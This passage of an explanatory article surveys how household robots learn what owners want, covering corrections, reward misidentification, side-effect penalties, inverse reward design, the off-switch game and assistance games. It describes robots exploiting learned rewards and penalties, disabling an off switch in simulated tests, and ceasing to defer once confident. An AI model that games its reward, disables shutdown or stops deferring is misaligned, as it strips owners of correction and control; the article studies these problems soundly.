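Corrections reduced side effects with the fewest requests in these tests, but a person had to supervise the robot constantly. Approvals needed many more requests. Rankings worked poorly alone but better when combined with corrections. One likely reason they worked poorly alone is that the software marks the higher-ranked action as acceptable, even when both are harmful. For example, an owner who has to choose between toys under the sofa and toys in the wardrobe would end up approving one of them. A "neither" button would prevent this.

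Caution also made the trained robot's routes less efficient. In a simulated city, they scored 49 on average, where lower is better, against 36 for a robot that ignored damage to the grass. All the tests used simulated domains, and the method assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, so the results give little indication of how many questions a real owner would tolerate.

### Corrections in working systems

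Companies already use corrections to train robots for household tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a method called Recap, in which the robot first learns from demonstrations. An expert then watches it work and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake. Recordings of these takeovers show the robot how to recover from those mistakes. Finally, the robot practises on its own, with rewards based on the outcome.

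After the robot trained on its own experience and the experts' corrections, its success rate and the number of successful espressos it made per hour both more than doubled. On some tasks, the failure rate fell by half or more. The company also had the robot fold 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. The gains come from corrections and practice together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

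The corrections in Recap mostly improve how the robot does a task whose goal is already fixed. When an expert demonstrates how to recover from a bad grasp, the robot learns to do the same, but it does not infer whether the owner wanted the shirts folded at all. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that corrections depend on a person noticing the right moment to step in and then doing better than the robot. This works for obvious mistakes, but less well for small losses of speed or precision. A remote expert who would notice the robot dropping a jigsaw would probably not notice that it should have left the jigsaw alone.

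The number of interventions can itself become a proxy. In a February 2026 post on Physical Intelligence's website, an operator of laundry-folding robots for homes and laundromats listed this number among its measures of progress. Fewer interventions may mean that the robots fold better or that the staff have become less attentive. A manufacturer that trained its robots to avoid interventions would also reward mistakes that nobody notices in time to intervene.

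### Learning from how a home is arranged

A robot can learn many of an owner's preferences from how they have already arranged a room, without asking questions. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark that tests whether a robot can learn a person's tidying preferences from earlier and current arrangements of their rooms and apply them to new objects and environments. This takes no effort from the owner, but an arrangement is as ambiguous as any other choice. A week's worth of letters may be on the coffee table because the owner keeps letters there, or because they haven't dealt with them yet.

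*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) treats leaving an object out of the arrangement as a separate decision, whereas tidying systems often assume that everything has a proper place. A small model learns one user's placement habits, and a language model helps when the small one is uncertain. Such a system could in principle learn that the jigsaw should stay out of the cupboard, but the language model would rely on general knowledge where the owner's habits are unusual.

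*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that a robot's need for personal feedback about an object depends on how consistently people place it. Questions are more useful for objects whose room depends on who lives in the home, such as keys, than for objects kept in much the same place in every home.

Even a perfect record of where things are leaves out who owns them and their sentimental value. *EgoAsk* (2026) counts both as personal knowledge that a household robot needs. A chipped mug in the sink looks like any other, and only the owner can tell the robot that it belonged to a grandparent.

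### When the robot can't see what matters

Feedback can correct the weights on a robot's features, but it can't add a feature the robot lacks. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a simulated robot that feeds a person from a spoon to show how much damage a missing feature can do. They trained the robot as in RLHF, but generated the comparisons from a formula for the true reward.

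The robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the reward model could observe everything that mattered, but in only 4.0% when the model could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited view that trained on the correct reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so the task could be done without observing the food, and the failures came from the learned reward.

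Under the choice model, more answers would not help the robot learn about something its features omit. Suppose a tidying robot's features count the toys on the floor and the minutes it takes, but do not include the state of the jigsaw. An evening that leaves the jigsaw intact and one that ruins it can then have identical features. Every set of weights gives the two evenings the same value, so under every guess about the weights, the owner is equally likely to choose either one. With each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every guess by 0.5, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged even after a thousand answers.

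Evenings usually differ in other ways too. If the robot happened to work slowly on the evenings when it left the jigsaw alone, the software may infer that the owner likes slow work. More answers of the same kind strengthen that inference, and training then produces a very slow robot that still boxes the jigsaw. In the feeding experiment, the reward model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and also rewarded joint angles and movements that had nothing to do with feeding.

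Raw information is not always enough either. Tien and colleagues also trained a robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm, which requires the right combination of contact, movement and force.

| Comparisons used in training | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Itches scratched successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% |
| None (correct reward) | | 97.0% |

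The reward model had all the measurements it needed but did not learn to combine them. Success rose sharply once the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. Similarly, a camera image of the jigsaw shows every piece, but a reward model may still need a separate signal that somebody is in the middle of doing it.

Giving the reward model all the relevant features did not guarantee success in feeding either. In the paper's main set of runs, such a model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 60.3% of the time. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The model learned to reward movement in that direction and kept rewarding it after the spoon had passed behind the person's head.

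New questions about the robot's latest behaviour may not fix this. Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds of new comparisons and retraining, and performance remained poor. Penalising unfamiliar situations made it worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. The network that measured unfamiliarity stayed fixed while the robot trained, which probably made it easier to exploit. These were preliminary tests in simulation, so better ways of asking questions may help more. But the main failures occurred with comparisons that followed the true reward exactly, and no owner's answers would be that accurate.

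### Noticing that no known objective fits

Ordinary Bayesian updating can hide a missing feature. Suppose the robot's model includes only two possible objectives, "clear surfaces" and "work fast". The owner pushes its arm away from the jigsaw, which leaves a surface cluttered and takes longer. The probability of this correction is 0.12 under "clear surfaces" and 0.05 under "work fast". If the two objectives started out equally likely, the probability of "clear surfaces" rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.05), or about 71%. The robot becomes more confident in "clear surfaces", even though that objective predicted the correction badly, because "work fast" predicted it even worse.

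A simple safeguard is to add a third possibility, that the owner wants something the robot can't measure, and have it assign every correction a probability of 0.5. Suppose this possibility starts at 10% and the two known objectives at 45% each. Its probability rises to about 40% after the push, and to about 77% after a second push like it. At that point the robot should stop adjusting its weights and ask the owner what is wrong.

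A careless owner can also produce corrections that no objective explains. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered, while a missing feature produces corrections in the same place, so their pattern helps to tell the two apart. The robot can also show the owner pairs of clips that it considers equally good. If ten such pairs differ only in the state of the jigsaw, an owner who doesn't care about the jigsaw has only a 1 in 512 chance of favouring the same state all ten times. A consistent preference therefore suggests that the robot has missed something the owner cares about.

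These checks fail when a visible feature happens to explain the corrections. If the robot can explain them all by assuming the owner likes slow work, it won't notice a problem until it works slowly and the owner still pushes its arm away. The robot therefore also has to test its explanation, for example by asking the owner to choose between an evening when it works slowly and boxes the jigsaw and one when it works fast and leaves the jigsaw intact.

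Identifying a missing feature is harder than noticing that one is missing. Tien and colleagues propose asking people directly which features matter and developing methods that learn high-level features. They consider it an open problem to learn a reward when some of its causes can't be observed.

### Tired, changeable and disagreeing owners

Owners make mistakes, especially at the end of a day. If the robot allows for one answer in ten being a slip, the first answer about the jigsaw raises the probability of "leave projects" to 72% instead of 77%, so random slips slow learning down. Habits can mislead the robot. If a tired owner always taps the clip on the left, the answers reflect the screen layout rather than what the owner wants, so the software should vary which clip appears there.

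Even a few wrong answers can do lasting damage when the software does not allow for them. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of unreliable rater. Some of the resulting reward models predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but the robots trained with them performed much worse. With just under 3% of the answers wrong, a larger set of comparisons appeared to make the robot worse. A manufacturer would have to test the robot's behaviour to find this problem, because prediction accuracy can miss it.

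Owners also change their minds. Ten answers in favour of leaving the jigsaw out make "leave projects" about 135,000 times as likely as "clear surfaces". If the owner then finishes the jigsaw and wants the table back, the robot needs seven opposite answers to reverse its conclusion. Giving less weight to old answers would speed this up, but the robot would then have to ask again about preferences that had not changed.

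When members of a household disagree, the robot can mistake two strong opinions for one weak one. Suppose one parent always chooses to leave the jigsaw out, the other always chooses to box it, and the software treats them as one person. Under "leave projects", the probability of one answer of each kind is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. Under "clear surfaces", it is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20, because the owner's choices would be less consistent. After five answers from each parent, the robot is 96% sure of "clear surfaces", although the answers are evenly split.

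Keeping separate weights for each person avoids this mistake, provided the robot can tell who is answering. The robot would then have an accurate model of each parent's preferences, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with the jigsaw.

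## What the instruction leaves unsaid

Suppose a vase stands on the floor between the sofa and the toy basket. The owner asks the robot to tidy the living room and doesn't mention the vase, because a person would know not to break it. The robot's score counts only the toys in the basket and the time taken, so a route through the vase scores slightly higher than a route around it. Corrections could teach the robot to avoid the vase, but only if someone is home to give them, and the first may come after the vase has broken. Researchers have therefore tried to protect things that nobody mentions. Some design the robot to limit its changes to the home, and others have it infer what the owner left unsaid.

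### Penalties for lost options

A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use these two cases to explain why a flat ban on irreversible changes would not work. They subtract a penalty from the reward at every step instead:

reward − β × d.

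Here d measures how far the robot has moved the world from a comparison state, called the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that change. The robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the large reward outweighs the penalty, but it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts lost options:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

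In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Suppose the vase is either intact or broken and the toys are either on the floor or in the basket, which makes four states. Before the robot starts, it can reach all four. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only two, so d is 0.5. Putting the toys away leaves d at 0, because the robot could take them out again.

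An older measure depends only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability adds a penalty for each broken vase, though a smaller one each time. If every vase is either intact or broken, the first breakage makes half of the states unreachable, the second another quarter and the third another eighth.

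The measure also gives all states equal weight. Throwing away an empty pizza box removes as many options as throwing away a letter, so a β large enough to make the robot keep the letters would also make it keep the pizza boxes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but then the owner has to supply some of what the instruction left out.

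The exact calculation is also impractical outside small simulated worlds, because it compares every pair of states. If each of the seventeen things in the living room can be in just two places, there are over 17 billion ordered pairs.

### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure, and each of the three that Krakovna and colleagues tested can misfire.

| Baseline | How it can misfire | Example from the paper | Equivalent at home |
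|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The robot stops other people from changing things | It takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it | It takes the biscuits away from a child |
| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work | It is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back on | It rescues a letter from the recycling, then puts it back |
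| The world as it would be if the robot had done nothing at this step | The robot ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause | A car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so spilling coffee costs nothing | A robot that would drop a full tray if it stopped moving pays nothing for dropping it |

The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, did best in the tests, but it needs an addition to handle delayed damage. When a robot sets a mug down on a sloping shelf, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the mug falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing. The software therefore simulates what would follow if the robot stopped now, and compares that with what would have followed if it had stopped one step earlier.

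### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what the robot could achieve if somebody gave it a different goal. They call this attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, and Q_i(a) is the most reward the robot could collect towards goal i after taking action a. The penalty for an action is

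Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|,

which the software divides by the sum of the Q_i(nothing), multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts from the reward.

Suppose the extra goals are carrying the vase to the window, sorting the letters and finishing the jigsaw, and that each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing for now. Walking through the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 10/30, or about 0.33. Multiplying by λ, which the researchers set to 0.67 by default, reduces the penalty to 0.22. If finishing the job is worth 1, the shortcut would have to save more than a fifth of the job's value to be worthwhile.

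The extra goals don't have to resemble anything the owner wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in their test with a crate. They argue that serious damage gets in the way of many goals at once, so a random handful will usually include some that it affects. They compared several versions of the penalty in five small simulated worlds, each testing for a different fault.

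| Method | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves its off switch working | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, compared with the start | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
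| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The full method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and the second row shows why. A robot that disables its off switch can still pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone does not apply. In a living room, however, penalising gains discourages the tidying that the owner asked for, because an empty floor makes it easier to vacuum, carry furniture and reach the window. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

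A large λ makes this worse. In the simulated worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the robot could no longer achieve anything else and its net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the robot never finished. A household robot stays on after tidying, so it would lose less by finishing, but its manufacturer would still have to find a λ that protects the vase without stopping the work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the same penalty for designers who suspect that their reward is wrong, and a larger λ makes behaviour more conservative there too.

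### Which side effects owners mind

Neither penalty distinguishes a loss the owner would mind from one they would not. In a 2021 survey, Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues found that people would tolerate side effects that endangered no one, but wanted as few of them as possible. Anand and Saisubramanian cite the survey as evidence that people are generally willing to give a robot more than one kind of feedback. However, people may be less tolerant when a robot has just broken their vase than when they are answering a survey.

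If owners mind some kinds of damage more than others, a robot should learn degrees of harm. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulation, breaking a vase on carpet is mild damage, with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, with a penalty of 10. Some damage was unavoidable, so a robot that classified outcomes only as "harmful" or "harmless" would have had no reason to choose the carpet.

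Owners may not want to supervise every decision. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 study of how much control people want over household robots, some participants gave lower ratings to a robot they would have to control because they doubted they could do it well. Some also disliked having a remote operator handle low-risk tasks because they did not want to waste the operator's time.

### What an intact vase reveals

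A robot can learn something about the vase before anyone gives feedback. Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people have already arranged a home to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If a fragile vase has survived in a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking round it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the vase was to break. Suppose it would survive a day with probability 0.99 if the family takes care of it, and 0.9 if nobody cares. Over 30 days, the chances of survival are 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 and 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. If the robot starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the family cares about it to

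0.74 / (0.74 + 0.04) ≈ 0.95.

If the vase arrived yesterday, the probability rises only to 0.52. If it stands in a glass cabinet where nobody could knock it over, the robot learns nothing from finding it intact. So the robot has to know or assume how long the room has been like this and how people would have moved about in it.

This could protect the jigsaw too. If the family has cleared everything else from the window ledge several times in a fortnight and left the tray there, they probably want it left alone. But the same reasoning suggests that somebody likes having the toys on the floor if they have been there all week, which contradicts the instruction to tidy up. The robot has to weigh the two, and for the toys it should follow the instruction because it is recent and plainly about them.

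According to Turner and colleagues, the method assumes that what people want is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. Krakovna and colleagues add that they expect the method to interfere with changes other people make, because it takes the starting state as its standard. A robot that has learned to preserve the arrangement of a room might put the vase back after the owner moves it.

### The instruction as evidence

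The owner's words, or a designer's reward, can also be read as evidence instead of as a full description of what to do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. A designer writes an objective with certain settings in mind and checks, at least roughly, that it produces good behaviour there. The objective therefore says a lot about what the designer wants in those settings and little about anything they did not contain. In symbols,

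P(r | designer wrote w for setting M) ∝ P(r) × exp(k × V_r(w, M)) / Z(r).

Here r is a guess at the true reward, and V_r(w, M) is how good the behaviour w produces in setting M would be if r were right. The number k measures how reliably designers pick objectives that work. Z(r) sums the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer tested the robot in a showroom with ten toys and no jigsaw. The designer could write one of two objectives, "toys in the basket" or "toys on the floor", and wrote the first. With k at 1, a designer who values each toy in the basket at 1 would almost certainly write it, while one who values each at −1 would do so about once in 22,000 times. If the robot initially gave these two values equal probability, it now assigns a probability close to 1 that toys belong in the basket.

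The robot has learned nothing about jigsaws. The showroom had none, so any difference in how the two objectives value boxing one would not have affected the result there or the designer's choice between them. The written objective gives jigsaws a reward of zero only because the designer never thought about them.

Suppose the robot considers it possible that boxing a jigsaw is worth 1, 0 or −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of the rewards it still considered possible. A robot that planned this way in the owner's living room would put the toys in the basket and leave the jigsaw on its tray. This caution is more useful than a general reluctance to change things, because it applies only where the room differs from the showroom.

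However, a real home differs from a showroom in nearly every respect, and a robot that assumes the worst about every unfamiliar object may do very little. Inverse reward design also assumes that the objective was right for the setting it was written for, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If the robot already earned full marks in the showroom by pushing toys under the sofa, it would treat that as what the designer wanted. The robot also has to notice that something is new. If its camera software labels jigsaw pieces as toys, the robot will put them in the basket without any added caution.

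### Letting the owner decide

All these methods have the robot guess, but an assistance game also lets it wait, watch and ask. The robot shares the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states this as three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. In this model a good rating has no value in itself, so toys under the sofa are worth −2 even if the owner sees a clear floor and is delighted.

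The best-known argument for building robots this way concerns the off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is to box the jigsaw. With probability 0.6 the owner has given up on it and wants the space back, which makes the plan worth 5. With probability 0.4 they are still working on it, and the plan is worth −5. Acting at once is worth

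0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, although it has no instruction to do so and thinks its plan is probably a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the owner is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

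Owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, and waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 3 − 5e.

This falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the robot helps more by going ahead without them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalises the calculation to any beliefs the robot has and to owners who err more often on bad plans than on good ones. An owner who taps "yes" to everything, for instance, errs on every bad plan but never on a good one, so waiting for that owner's answer is worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as not asking.

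### A wrong model of the owner

The robot has to estimate e, and its estimate may be too high or too low. Suppose the owner errs one time in ten, so that waiting is worth 2.5, but the robot believes they err half the time and that waiting is worth only 0.5. It acts at once and on average gets 1.5 less than it would have by waiting. If the owner is instead wrong half the time and the robot thinks them infallible, it waits and on average gets 0.5 less than it would have by acting. In this example the robot loses less by trusting the owner too much than by trusting them too little, though that could change with a less reliable owner or a better plan.

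Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A household robot has to judge when to defer to each of several people. A four-year-old who shouts "stop" as the robot picks up the kitchen scissors is not a reliable judge of where scissors belong, but may have seen that the cat is underneath. A rational adult who is at work and can't see the room can also be a poor judge. Someone who gets the message "May I move the tray?" may approve without knowing which tray.

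### A robot that becomes certain

The argument also depends on how uncertain the robot is about its plan. Suppose the plan gains 5 if it is good and loses 5 if it is bad, and the robot thinks it is good with probability p. When p is above 0.5, waiting is better than acting only if the owner's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
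|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 4.95 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As the robot learns about its owner, p moves towards 0 or 1, and the incentive to wait disappears. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a version of it, in which a robot whose owner has limited rationality keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that nobody should build such systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

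If a robot is 99% sure and its confidence is justified, it will make only one mistake in a hundred, and constant questions would be a nuisance. But a robot that can't represent what the owner wants may become more confident in the wrong objective with every push away from the jigsaw, and then stop deferring when the owner most needs it to. Turner and colleagues cite Ryan Carey's 2018 demonstration that the assistance-game approach needs a correct description of the rewards people might have.

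Allowing for the possibility that the owner wants something the robot can't measure also offers some protection here. If the robot always assigns a 10% chance to all its guesses being wrong and the plan being harmful, p can't exceed 0.9, and the robot will keep deferring to anyone who errs less than one time in ten. However, this means it never becomes fully independent, even when putting away toys.

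### When the owner can't get through

Even a robot that is only fairly sure can be impossible to correct if it misreads what the owner does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a simulated person and robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one more, followed by the robot. The two possible designs have either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

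A person who wants both blocks at the side will put theirs at the side. A person who wants the mixed design may start with either position, so they put the first block at the side half the time. If the robot gave the side design a probability b beforehand, then after a side placement the probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still assigns the mixed design a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the mixed design and puts its block at the side, so the result is the mixed design either way. Whenever the robot initially assigns the mixed design a probability above two-thirds, a person who wants the other design cannot get it.

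The robot goes wrong because it assumes that the person acts as if alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have it assume that the person chooses partly to be understood. Somebody who wanted the mixed design would then start on top, because that move leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the side design. In the ideal case of a fully rational person, the robot can identify the intended design from one move, whatever it believed before.

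Their proof covers tasks where the person loses nothing by sending such a signal, and it assumes that people signal the way the robot expects. A person who wants the mixed design and doesn't think about the robot will still put the first block at the side half the time, and the new robot will then build the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention this kind of criticism and reply that their robot is at least more responsive to what people do. In a household robot, that responsiveness seems worth the risk if mistakes are easy to undo, since the owner can see the result and try again, but not if a casual gesture might send the letters to the shredder.

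### Asking only when the answer matters

Wängberg and colleagues report that, in the original analysis, a robot that is too uncertain asks too many questions to be useful. It could defer so often that its owner would rather do the tidying. The remedy is to weigh the expected benefit of each question against the burden of interrupting the owner. In the jigsaw example, a perfect answer raises the expected value from 1 to 3, so the question is worth asking if the interruption reduces that value by less than 2. When the robot is already 99% sure, an answer adds only 0.05, and almost any interruption would outweigh that gain.

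This differs from choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most. The robot may assign equal odds to a letter being from the bank or the school, in which case the answer would give it one bit of information. But if all letters go in the same tray, the answer wouldn't change what the robot does, so asking has no value.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant on this principle. It generates several guesses about what the user wants, predicts how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much the answer would improve its plan. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks with more than 230 household objects and users who had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks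 served first.

With examples of other users, the new assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did about 6 points better than one that always asked, so asking more questions did not guarantee a better result. Without the examples, it roughly matched the one that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

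These results suggest that the number of questions is manageable, but the users were simulated and the assistant had to ask everything before it started work. A robot discovers a jigsaw under the newspapers only after lifting them. More than 40% of preferences also remained unsatisfied.

In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant learned to rely on corrections and interrupted people less. A household robot could likewise move cushions without asking, since the owner can put them back in a second, but it should ask before moving anything breakable. General-purpose reasoning models did not learn by themselves when to ask and when to rely on corrections. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

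### From Minecraft to the living room

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to the video game Minecraft, where a software assistant helps a player build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change.

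A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses about the house early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the player from building.

In the AssistanceZero method, a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose a move. Working with a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house, and the player's own building actions fell from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and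 4.0 for an expert human helper.

The assistant also learned from corrections without being trained specifically to do so. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A tidying robot that generalised as well would leave the knitting alone after its owner stopped it from clearing away a jigsaw.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee for a person and an assistant who play the same game over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe are different turn out to be the same.

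A home does not meet the conditions of that proof. The proof requires the person to follow a learning algorithm as well. It allows the person's wishes to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so it does not cover a robot that persuades its owner to like clutter. It also assumes that the assistant learns the true reward after every round, whereas a household robot gets only a rating.

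AssistanceZero avoids that last difficulty by training in simulation, where the software has the plan of the house and can count the wrong blocks. To train a tidying robot the same way, someone would first have to write down what each simulated family wants done with its vases, letters and jigsaws. The training would also need a realistic model of how people behave around the robot. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses in a game. Mistakes in that game are quicker to fix than a broken vase, because anyone can remove a wrong block with one more action.
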